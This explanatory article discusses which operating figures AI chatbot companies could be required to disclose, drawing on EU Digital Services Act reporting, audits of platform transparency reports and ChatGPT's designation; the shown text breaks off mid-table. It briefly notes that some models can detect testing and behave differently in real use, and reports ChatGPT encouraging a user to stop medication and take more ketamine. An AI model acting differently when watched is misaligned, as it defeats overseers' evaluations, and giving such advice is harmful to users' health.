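# Transparency requirements for large language models: which operating figures frontier AI developers could be required to disclose

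## What an operating metric is

Transparency requirements for large language models oblige AI companies to disclose information about systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A company can describe how it built a system, publish test results, or count what happens when people use it. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets disclosure and risk duties for online intermediaries, already requires search engines and social networks to publish regular figures on how they run. In August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in the law's strictest tier. Whether similar figures make sense for language models depends on what they would count, which depends on how these products work.

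### How a language model answers

A large language model is a program that uses patterns in an enormous body of text to estimate what comes next in a passage. It works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could plausibly continue with "right", "around" or "back". The model gives each candidate token a probability. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step known as sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If "right" had a probability of 70%, "around" 20% and "back" 10%, about one answer in ten would end in "back" even when the software was working correctly.

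Developers limit the randomness somewhat. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes how the software avoids nonsense by choosing only from the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 99% or 99.9%. Answers can still vary considerably, because they can run to hundreds of tokens and a different choice early on can change everything after it.

Switching off the randomness does not fully solve this. Developers can set a model's "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test of this setting on an open model, Qwen3. The company's researchers sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace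 as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because a server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can produce a slightly different sum, which can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. When the researchers rewrote the calculation so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers matched, but the software ran more slowly.

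One good answer from a chatbot is weak evidence about the next one. Suppose it gives a harmful reply to a particular question once in 1,000 tries. Nearly everyone who checks will see a harmless reply, but a service that gets the question a million times a day will send about 1,000 harmful ones. The important figure is the rate of harmful replies, which the company running the service is best placed to measure.

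### What surrounds the model

The products people use contain much more than a model. The company writes a "system prompt", a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every user message. The product may also add notes from earlier conversations, web search results or the user's files. Classifiers, automatic systems that label text (for example, as a policy violation), screen the model's inputs and outputs.

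Changes to these other parts can alter the answers even when the model stays the same. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its programming tool to three such changes. The company had reduced how much the model reasoned by default before answering. A bug repeatedly deleted the record of earlier reasoning from some sessions. A new line in the system prompt instructed the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. The company's usual tests found no problem with that line, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation.

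The product can also switch models in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and that OpenAI kept retraining on signals such as users' own switches between models. Smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes classifiers that check every request to a Fable model, along with any memory, files and search results that come with it. If the classifiers flag certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model answers instead, and a label in Anthropic's apps shows which model replied. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting soon after Fable 5 came out.

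The filters change too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests, while the product kept its name. A model version is one fixed state of a model, and a quarterly figure for "Claude" or "ChatGPT" will usually average over several versions and many different settings around them.

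### The definition and its neighbours

An operating metric is a figure computed repeatedly, by the same method, from an AI system while it does real work for somebody, so that readers can compare one period with the next. That work includes work for the developer's own staff. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists usage among the things companies should disclose about models they run internally. When a company publishes operating metrics on a schedule, it produces a transparency report, a format that telecommunications companies and social networks have used since about 2010.

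An operating metric is a narrower concept than monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, counts any type of measurement as monitoring once a system is in at least partial operation. It sorts monitoring into six categories, from whether the system still works as intended to its large-scale effects on people. An operating metric could belong to any of the six, but it has to be a number that is measured repeatedly.

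Four other kinds of disclosure are often called transparency. The first is facts about how a company built a model, such as the training data or the energy used, which stay fixed once the model exists. The second is test scores from before release, which describe the model under controlled conditions. Rao and colleagues point out that such conditions leave out most of what happens in real use. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real use. The third is a written safety policy, which describes what the company intends to do. It contains no measurements, but an operating metric can show whether the company followed it. The fourth is an incident report, which notifies an authority about one serious event. It can go into far more depth than any statistic, but a rate can't be calculated from incident reports alone because nobody has counted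 the occasions on which nothing happened.

Existing transparency work focuses mostly on these four. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure indicators. Of these, 34 cover how a company built its model, 30 cover the model itself, including its testing and release, and 36 cover its distribution and use. By the definition above, only about six of the 100 call for an operating metric, such as the amount of usage, its geographic spread or how often the company enforces its usage policy. None calls for the rate of a particular harm. Company disclosures have a similar gap. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 providers and concluded that the public has more information on AI usage than ever but still does not know how prevalent the harms are.

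### Five hard cases

A monthly count of banned accounts is an operating metric because it comes from a system in use and the company can repeat the count. However, it measures the company's enforcement rather than the amount of misuse. Bans can double because misuse doubled or because a better classifier caught more of it, and the count alone doesn't show which happened.

The share of weekly users who mention suicide plans is also an operating metric, as long as the company keeps computing it. OpenAI has published an estimate of this kind. This share measures only what users write, so the company would need a separate figure for how well the chatbot replies.

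A benchmark score, the result of a standard set of test questions, is not an operating metric. The case is harder to classify when a company sends the same questions to its live product every day, as Anthropic committed to doing after its 2025 faults. The answers then come through the real filters and servers, so a sudden drop in the score can reveal a breakdown. It seems best to still call this a test score, since no user asked the questions and the result cannot show how often users encounter a problem. But the distinction is small here, and a regulator might reasonably want both kinds of figure.

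The computing power a company uses each month to answer users would count as an operating metric. The computing power used to train a model clearly does not, because that figure is final when training ends and describes how the company built the model.

The time taken to notice a single fault is a detail of an incident. The median over all faults found in a quarter is an operating metric, and potentially a useful one if it is carefully defined. In 2025 Anthropic introduced a routing bug on August 5, opened an investigation in late August and deployed a fix on September 4. The bug was therefore noticed about three weeks after it was introduced and fixed after 30 days. For the three changes of spring 2026, Anthropic gives dates showing that they lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. It does not give the day on which staff first recognised each one, so outsiders cannot calculate the time to notice. The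 median also excludes faults that nobody notices, so a company that looks less hard could report a better figure.

### The five parts of a figure

An operating metric needs an event, a denominator, a period, a method of detection and a margin of error. If any of these is missing, the reader cannot tell what the number means.

An invented example shows how much the denominator matters. In one week, a chatbot's 100 million users hold 400 million conversations and receive 2 billion replies. The chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine in 200,000 of those replies, which are spread across 160,000 conversations with 100,000 people. About 4 million of the 400 million conversations are about doses of medicine, including all 160,000 that contain a dangerous recommendation.

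| Denominator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 200,000 of 2 billion | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| All conversations | 160,000 of 400 million | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 |
| All weekly users | 100,000 of 100 million | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| Conversations about doses | 160,000 of 4 million | 4%, or 1 in 25 |

Every row is correct, but a company that wanted to reassure people would publish the first, while a person about to ask the chatbot about a dose would want the last. The company could also easily lower the first figure without making the chatbot safer. If it adds a feature that produces another 2 billion harmless replies a week, such as email summaries, the rate per reply halves to 0.005%, but the same number of people receive dangerous advice.

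Figures for real faults vary in the same way. Anthropic reported that a 2025 routing bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to one Claude model, and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. On Google's cloud service, the affected share of requests stayed below 0.0004%.

The event needs a definition precise enough that two people reading the same conversation would usually agree on whether it occurred. For example, "dangerous dose" has to mean something like "above the maximum on the product label", and the definition has to specify whether a reply with a warning still counts.

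Lengthening the measurement period changes figures per user more than figures per reply. If 0.1% of users receive bad advice each week, the figure over four weeks is about 0.4% when different people are affected each week and 0.1% when the same people are.

The method of detection is usually a classifier, sometimes with human reviewers behind it. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. When a company replaces the classifier, its figures can change sharply even though the users and the model have not changed. For example, the number of switches fell sharply in August 2026 because the biology filter for Fable 5 had been retrained, and anyone using that number to measure dangerous requests would have wrongly concluded that those requests had fallen too.

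The margin of error comes partly from reading a sample of conversations instead of all of them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which called for transparency reports on generative AI, that a small sample was enough to estimate frequencies. The sample size needed depends on how rare the event is. In the invented example, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about four bad ones, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01% to 0.1%. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 40 and narrow the interval to between 0.03% and 0.05%. These intervals assume that the detection method makes no mistakes, so the true uncertainty is wider. Companies could report all this without much trouble, but one participant in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that uncertainty in monitoring is "underappreciated, in fact,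 ignored".

### Four readers

The same figure can go to the public, a regulator, an auditor or an approved researcher, and each can use it differently. The DSA provides for all of them. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how it requires the largest platforms to publish regular reports and audit results and to share data with outside researchers.

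The public includes journalists, investors and people affected by a product they have never used. They cannot ask follow-up questions, so published figures need to come with explanations. Even "user" needs one, as Bommasani and colleagues note, because companies remove duplicates differently when they count people. A regulator can ask follow-up questions and receive figures that would be risky to publish, such as how often a particular filter misses an attack. Charnock and colleagues therefore separate public documents from private periodic reports to authorities.

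An auditor checks the company's arithmetic and methods against its own records, and so needs to see the classifier's error rates and a sample of the underlying cases. An approved researcher wants the data to study questions the company did not think to ask. Privacy is a bigger obstacle to researcher access than to other kinds of access, because conversation logs can contain personal data that a company may not legally share without consent.

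## What search engines and social networks must disclose, and what it has shown

Companies began publishing operating figures voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues trace the practice to 2010, when Google first reported how often governments had asked it to remove content or hand over information. It had received more than 1,200 requests from 36 jurisdictions. Brazil had made 398, covering over 19,000 items, and Google complied with 68 of them.

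LinkedIn, Microsoft and Twitter soon followed. Six companies published such reports in 2012 and more than 60 did in 2015, with most of the growth coming after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US surveillance. Also in 2015, the online marketplace Etsy became the first platform to report how it enforced its own rules, which extended the reports beyond government demands to how companies treated their users. Campaign groups encouraged the practice by ranking companies on their openness. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published transparency reports. After that, new voluntary reporting by the major platforms fell steeply, and Twitter, by then called X, stopped updating its transparency page.

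Even the best voluntary reports were hard to use. Each company chose what to count and how to count it, so two networks' removal totals could measure different things. Outsiders rarely had enough access to check the figures, and some critics dismissed the reports as marketing. Others asked whether the money spent on producing them would be better spent on reducing harm.

### Duties by size and type of service

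The DSA made reporting compulsory in the EU, and its duties grow with the size and role of the service. Article 15 covers "intermediary services", which range from internet access providers to social networks, but exempts micro and small enterprises. Article 24 adds duties for online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public. Article 42 adds more for very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population.

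| Service | What it must publish | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediary services | Orders from national authorities, moderation on the company's own initiative, complaints, and the use and accuracy of automated tools | Yearly |
| Hosting services | All of the above, plus notices from people reporting illegal content | Yearly |
| Online platforms | All of the above, plus disputes taken to outside settlement bodies and suspensions of repeat offenders | Yearly |
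| Very large online platforms | All of the above, plus the number of moderators and the accuracy of automated tools for each EU language, and users in each EU country | Every six months |
| Very large search engines | The duties of intermediary services, plus users in each EU country | Every six months |

Article 24 also imposes two duties separate from these reports. Platforms and search engines must publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months, which shows whether they have reached the 45 million threshold. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must also give the user a "statement of reasons" and send a version without personal data to a public database run by the European Commission. Each entry records details such as the type of content, the ground for the decision and whether it was automated, but does not identify the post or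 the user.

The Commission enforces the rules for the largest services and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). National authorities supervise the other services. Because so much depends on whether a service is designated as one of the largest, companies challenge the designation. Amazon and Zalando challenged theirs, lost in the EU's General Court and have appealed. The Commission's latest additions, in August 2026, were Roblox and Reddit as platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine.

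The early reports contained some useful information, including figures that X had no obvious reason to volunteer. Bommasani and colleagues point to X's first report under the DSA, which listed more than 2,000 moderators who worked in English but at most two each for languages such as Italian, Dutch and Polish.

### The common templates

The first reports under the DSA came in different formats and were hard to compare. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) therefore introduced two standard templates, one for numbers and one for written explanations, which companies have had to use since July 1, 2025. Very large services must publish a report for each half of the calendar year within two months of its end. They must use a machine-readable format. If they later correct a figure, they must mark the change, explain it and keep every version public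 for at least five years.

The instructions explain how to count specific cases. If two people report the same video, the company counts two notices. If one government order lists ten items and another lists one, the company counts two orders and eleven items. A moderator who speaks three languages is counted under each language but only once in the total. Companies enter a zero when something could have happened but did not, and leave the field blank when it could not have happened on that service.

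When a company calculates the median time taken to act on a notice, it may also leave out notices on which it decided not to act. A platform that rejected nine in ten notices after a month and acted on the rest after an hour could therefore report a median of one hour. Companies must also report how accurate their automated tools are, but they choose how to measure accuracy and describe the method in words. They report how often users saw content that broke the rules, for example as a share of all views, in a free-text field, which makes the figures hard to compare using software.

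### Checking the first harmonised reports

The first reports to use the new templates covered the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the reports of eight large networks: Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. They also collected all 630 million entries that the eight had sent to the public database for the same six months. They examined whether the companies had followed the Commission's instructions, and whether each company's report on its moderation matched its database entries. They found problems on both counts at all eight.

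In one of the oddest results, YouTube declared 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. The DSA counts businesses as well as people, so a country can have more users than residents. To allow for this, the researchers compared each platform's users in a country with the sum of the country's residents, businesses and average monthly foreign tourists. For the Netherlands, adding 8.5 million businesses and 2 million tourists brings the sum to only 28.5 million. Google, which owns YouTube, complained in its report that the Commission had given no precise guidance. It also blamed privacy limits on tracking people across devices, which can cause one person with a phone and a laptop to be counted twice. But the figures covered signed-in users, and Google itself wrote that a count should not generally exceed residents plus businesses.

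The error does not affect YouTube's legal status, because its EU total of 479 million users is more than ten times the threshold of 45 million. For a service close to the threshold, a similar overcount would determine which rules apply.

The companies also differed in how quickly they sent their decisions to the database, which the law requires them to do "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat usually sent theirs on the same day, and YouTube took about a day. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days, and it sent nothing on 36 days. X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period and had a median delay of 30.9 days.

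The two sources disagreed even more, though in principle their counts should match. The table shows moderation that each company carried out on its own initiative under its terms of service.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
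| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest reported totals within about 10% of the number of actions they had entered in the database. LinkedIn and Snapchat reported nearly 30 times as many actions as they had entered, and YouTube over 170 times as many. But for actions that followed a notice of illegal content, Snapchat entered about 1.76 million in the database and reported 2,961. Readers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how much Snapchat moderates, depending on which source and which type of action they looked at.

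X sends the database only its decisions about illegal content, which explains the "none" in the table. Those entries also have problems. X labelled almost all of them as concerning synthetic media (content that software has generated or altered). It also reported handling nearly all of them without automation on the same day the content was posted, which the researchers consider implausible.

Other platforms' reports also failed to match their database entries on automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no database entries as fully automated. Pinterest reported very high levels of fully automated moderation, but 99% of its database entries were for decisions that were only partly automated. The researchers suspect that many companies read the same terms differently, or that separate teams prepare the two sets of figures. That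 seems more likely than deliberate concealment, since a company hiding something would presumably make the two sets match.

### Three numbers for the same tool

The accuracy of automated tools matters most for AI companies, because they too would rely on classifiers to count harmful conversations. The templates require three figures. Accuracy is the share of all items that the tool labels correctly. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of rule-breaking items that the tool catches.

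Most of the platforms reported near-perfect values. Facebook reported accuracy of 100% but recall of 52%, so its tools missed almost half of what they should have caught. YouTube reported accuracy of 98.9% and recall of 0.15% for user content.

These pairs are possible when violations are rare, even though they look contradictory. If one post in 100 breaks the rules, a tool that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Readers therefore need to know what material the company tested the tool on, but the templates do not prescribe any test material.

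The three published figures give a rough estimate of the share of tested items that broke the rules, if a company calculated all three on the same material. For each rule-breaking item, a tool with recall *r* and precision *q* makes on average 1 − *r* misses and *r*(1 − *q*)/*q* false alarms. Dividing the tool's overall error rate by the sum of the two gives the share. TikTok's tool had 0.062 misses and 0.023 false alarms per rule-breaking item, and an overall error rate of 0.082, so the share is 0.082 divided by 0.085, or about 0.96. The last column below gives the results of this calculation, which is not part of the study.

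| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

YouTube's figures are consistent with a test on ordinary content. They imply that in a million items, about 10,800 would break the rules and the tool would catch 16 of them. X and TikTok seem to have tested their tools on material that mostly broke the rules, perhaps posts that users or filters had already flagged. Snapchat's figures cannot all describe the same material, because a tool with that precision and recall would have an accuracy of at least about 89%. The company may have averaged the results of several tools.

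The choice of material can greatly change a figure. A hypothetical tool that catches 94% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts would have a precision of 99.6% on material where 96 posts in 100 break the rules, but only about 9% where one post in 100 does. The columns for X and YouTube therefore measure different things despite having the same headings, and ranking the companies by them would be a mistake.

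The breakdown by language, which could have shown whether the tools work worse in smaller languages, was incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content, which suggests that the Commission had required a number that some companies could not produce.

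### How to write a better rule

Trujillo and colleagues scored each company's reporting from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). They gave completeness the most weight because a reader can fix bad formatting but cannot reconstruct missing data. The scores involve judgement and cover only the reporting, not the moderation. X received 1.00 for its database entries and 4.67 for its report, tying with Facebook and Instagram for the highest report score.

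Anyone who had seen only the report would have rated X among the most transparent of the eight companies. The problems came to light because the DSA makes platforms report the same activity twice, once as totals and once decision by decision. A rule that required only a half-yearly report from AI companies would lack this check. Still, an outsider who finds that two figures disagree can't tell which one to believe, and the company could have made the same mistake in two figures that agree.

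The researchers also recommend that software check every report before publication, which would cost little and catch many errors. X, for example, reported more English-proficient moderators than total moderators. TikTok used country codes in place of some language codes, and YouTube supplied a link to a PDF where the template called for user numbers. But software can't verify that a decision a company labels "automated" really was. That requires a precise definition with worked examples in the rule, and someone to compare the figures with the company's internal records.

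Strict templates can exclude useful information. YouTube departed from the standard format by reporting on advertisements separately, which made its data harder to process but more informative. Its two counts of actions against ads agreed within 2%, and it reported recall of 99.96% for ads and 0.15% for user content, a difference that a single combined figure would have hidden. The researchers suggest allowing such additions under set conditions, which seems sensible for chatbots as well, since companies build them in different ways.

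The templates did make errors easier to find. Earlier researchers had to compare reports and database entries by hand, whereas the common format let Trujillo and colleagues do much of the work with software. Someone still has to look for errors, though, and have the power to get them fixed. These were the first reports of their kind, so later ones may improve as companies correct their systems and the Commission clarifies its instructions.

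### The fine against X

The Commission has used that power to enforce transparency rules, though not over the figures themselves. On December 5, 2025, it fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches. X sold blue checkmarks that misled users about who had been verified, which exposed them to impersonation and other scams. Its public archive of advertisements, a kind that every very large platform must keep, lacked information and was unreliable. X also obstructed researchers who were entitled to study its public data.

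The last two breaches concern transparency duties, but neither involves the half-yearly reports or the database of moderation decisions. The decision is therefore little guide to how the Commission would treat a company that published wrong figures.

X had 60 working days to propose a remedy for the checkmarks and 90 to deal with the other two breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X, its owner Elon Musk and xAI Holdings each appealed to the General Court on February 16, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*.

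X drew up a plan to meet the two transparency duties. It promised to improve the search tools and add information in the advertising archive, decide on researchers' applications faster, and give free access to public data. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, found the plan insufficient in June, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission accepted it anyway on July 16 after clarifying several points (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

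The case has also become a diplomatic dispute. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in court and accused the Commission of exceeding its authority to regulate American companies. A Commission spokesperson answered that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission investigated X for two years before fining it, and X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan. If the audit follows on schedule, outsiders will have waited more than three years from the start of the investigation to learn whether X has fixed its archive and data access.

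## Whether platform disclosure rules fit a chatbot

ChatGPT entered the DSA's strictest tier because of its search function, which OpenAI launched in October 2024. Outsiders could follow its growth in the user numbers that the DSA requires search engines to publish. The first two figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*; the third from Euronews (2025); the fourth from Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*; and the last from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

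| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

ChatGPT search was just under the threshold of 45 million monthly users in spring 2025 and far above it six months later. Bing, one of the two search engines already in the strictest tier, had about 155 million monthly users in the second half of 2025, according to Microsoft's *EU Digital Services Act information*.

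The European Commission began assessing ChatGPT in October 2025. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, hoped to finish by the end of March. The Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026. OpenAI has four months to meet the additional duties, and the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as "by January 2027".

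### What the designation covers

The European Commission considers ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to people's queries, "including by searching the web". The designation also gives the Commission power to investigate how the service works and, "where applicable, any related system".

This leaves open how much of ChatGPT the stricter duties cover. The user numbers that triggered the designation count only people who used the search function, but the designation names ChatGPT as a whole. Someone who asks for help with a wedding speech or talks about feeling lonely may never trigger a web search. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, drawing on reporting by Politico, gives the example of a local election. The rules should apply when a user asks for the candidates' names, but they may not apply to a conversation about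 whom to vote for. In early September the Commission had not yet published the full decision, so lawyers could not tell whether, or where, it drew a line between covered and uncovered uses.

Vermeulen and Lemoine, who advise on technology policy, point to Snapchat as a precedent. The Commission designated it because of its social networking features, not its private messaging service. But they see a case for treating ChatGPT's chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, told Politico that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine". She worries that the strictest duties will not cover emotional dependency and addictive design.

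The share of ChatGPT queries that trigger a web search would show how much of the product is left out if the rules are read as covering only search. OpenAI could calculate this share easily. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) puts it at 46%, but the magazine article the paper cites seems to date from 2023, before ChatGPT search existed.

The label also affects which figures OpenAI has to publish. Unlike a platform, a search engine does not have to report users' notices of illegal content or send each moderation decision to the public database. Google's table of notices for the first half of 2025, for example, has columns for Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but none for Search. OpenAI may therefore avoid, for its search function, the double reporting that exposed so many discrepancies at social networks.

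### Searching and composing

The argument for extending platform rules to chatbots is that chatbots do the job of a search engine and expose people to similar risks, and that companies can compute similar figures for them.

Article 3(j) of the DSA is the legal basis for comparing a chatbot to a search engine. It defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject. The query can be a keyword, a phrase or "other input", and the service can return results "in any format". ChatGPT fits this description fairly well when it searches the web, because it turns the user's request into a search, reads the pages it finds and writes a summary with links. Some websites block it, but Lorente and Gardhouse point out that Google also indexes only a fraction of the web.

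One objection to applying platform disclosure rules to chatbots is that a search engine ranks existing pages, while a language model composes something new. Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, explains in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the DSA covers only intermediaries, which the law assumes are essentially neutral towards content that other people produce. A company whose model writes the answer looks more like a publisher.

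A chatbot can also make errors when it combines sources, which a search engine cannot do by ranking pages. Suppose one web page gives the adult dose of a medicine and another gives the age from which children can take it. If the chatbot combines them and recommends the adult dose for a child, the answer is dangerous even though both pages are correct. Removing either page from the index would not solve the problem, and a count of removed pages would not reveal it.

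Supporters of designation reply that the law already allows for this, since results can come in any format. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the EU's AI Act, a separate law, also describes a chatbot searching the web and combining what it finds with its existing knowledge as a way of providing a search engine. Google and Bing now put AI-written summaries above their links, and nobody suggests they have stopped being search engines. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) adds that the Commission took a "functional approach" when it fined X, giving more weight to what a company does than to its formal classification. The Commission has been similarly flexible under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. According to Search Engine Journal, a July 2026 decision under that law allowed chatbots that search the web to obtain Google's search data if they meet the law's own definition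 of a search engine.

These replies seem convincing for answers that draw on a web search, but they are much weaker for answers that come only from the model's training. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that those answers should count too because a trained model stores knowledge somewhat like an index does, and they cite research showing that simple mathematical operations can extract some facts from a model's internal state. But a model answering only from its training does not search any websites. The AI Act's recital applies only "to the extent that" the chatbot performs searches, and the DSA counts a person as a user of a search engine only if they see indexed information. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that this wording may be a problem for their argument, but answer that a strict reading would put form over substance. A regulator who wanted figures on all of ChatGPT's answers would still be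 safer with a law that explicitly covered them.

### The hybrid argument

Lorente and Gardhouse also think the search label describes only part of ChatGPT. They argue that the product is a hybrid of a search engine and an online platform, and that OpenAI should have to assess the risks of both.

Under the DSA, a hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request, and a platform is a hosting service that also spreads that information to the public. ChatGPT stores people's prompts so that they can return to earlier conversations, which Lorente and Gardhouse consider an implicit request for storage. However, it does not spread those prompts to the public. Users can create a link to a conversation, but other people need the link to find it.

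The argument is stronger for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users create by adding instructions or files. Their makers can list them in a public directory where any registered user can find them, which is close to uploading a video or an app. OpenAI evidently accepts part of this argument, since its 2025 report includes GPTs and cites the DSA's article on platforms. But outsiders don't know how many people in the EU use custom GPTs, so they can't tell whether this part of ChatGPT would pass the 45 million threshold on its own.

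Other scholars object that users request a chatbot's answers but do not provide them. Lorente and Gardhouse agree that the answers do not meet the definition of hosting, and base their argument on prompts and custom GPTs instead. Platform law also includes a "safe harbour", which protects companies from liability for material that users upload. The Next Web argues that calling all of ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers were somebody else's content, which could have given OpenAI a valuable legal defence.

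Accepting the hybrid argument would add useful reporting on custom GPTs and shared conversations, but little on ordinary answers, because neither of the two categories was designed for them. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, says ChatGPT has a third function, similar to that of a publisher of its own content.

### Similar risks in private

The DSA requires the largest services to assess several types of risk, including illegal content, threats to fundamental rights and elections, and harm to health and to minors. Lorente and Gardhouse find that ChatGPT poses comparable dangers in each. A social network can spread instructions for a crime, a search engine can lead people to them, and a chatbot can write them on request, adapted to what the user already knows. On health, they describe a New York Times investigation, which reported that ChatGPT encouraged a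 man to stop taking prescribed medication and use more ketamine.

These examples show that such harms can happen, but showing that the risks are equally large would require rates that nobody outside the companies has.

Harm also spreads differently on social networks and chatbots. A social network can show one dangerous post to a million people, and its ranking system may promote the post because it attracts attention, whereas a chatbot's answer normally has one reader. Much of platform law deals with public content, so the DSA's definition of a platform excludes private exchanges.

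A chatbot can cause harm on a large scale by giving similar bad advice in a million separate conversations, and this may be harder to detect than a viral post. If a million people see the same post, one of them is likely to recognise the mistake and report it, and a journalist can look at it too. A chatbot's bad answer is visible only to the person who asked, who often asked because they didn't know the answer. The privacy of chats is therefore a reason to want figures from the company, since only the company has an overall view.

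The privacy of chatbot conversations is a reason for caution, because somebody or something has to read them to produce the figures. Private messaging services raise the same difficulty, though the comparison is imperfect because a chatbot company's own software writes half of every conversation. Companies also already scan much of this material. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company runs classifiers on conversations in real time to enforce its rules. Adding up what such classifiers find would intrude little further on privacy. Having people check a sample of conversations would intrude more, though the company could limit this by removing names and keeping the sample small.

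User reports are a less intrusive source, but they depend on the company handling them properly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form in September 2025. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl from Dublin in two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. They then reported harmful replies, and CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Two conversations by one group can't establish how OpenAI treats reports in general. A published response rate could help establish that, but the DSA's median time to act would not, because it can leave out rejected notices.

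### Counting a company's own words

The claim that companies can compute the same kinds of figures for chatbots is the weakest of the three. The DSA's reports mostly count content moderation, which the law defines as action against material "provided by recipients of the service". This suits a social network, where users write the posts and the company removes some of them. With a chatbot, users write the requests and the company's model writes the answers, so a company could report fully on its moderation of users while leaving out everything the model wrote.

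Extending the definition to blocked answers would not solve the problem. In the invented example below, 1,000 people each month ask a chatbot for help with a crime. The model refuses some requests, and a filter blocks some of the answers it gives.

| | January | July, with a better model | July, with a broken filter |
|---|---|---|---|
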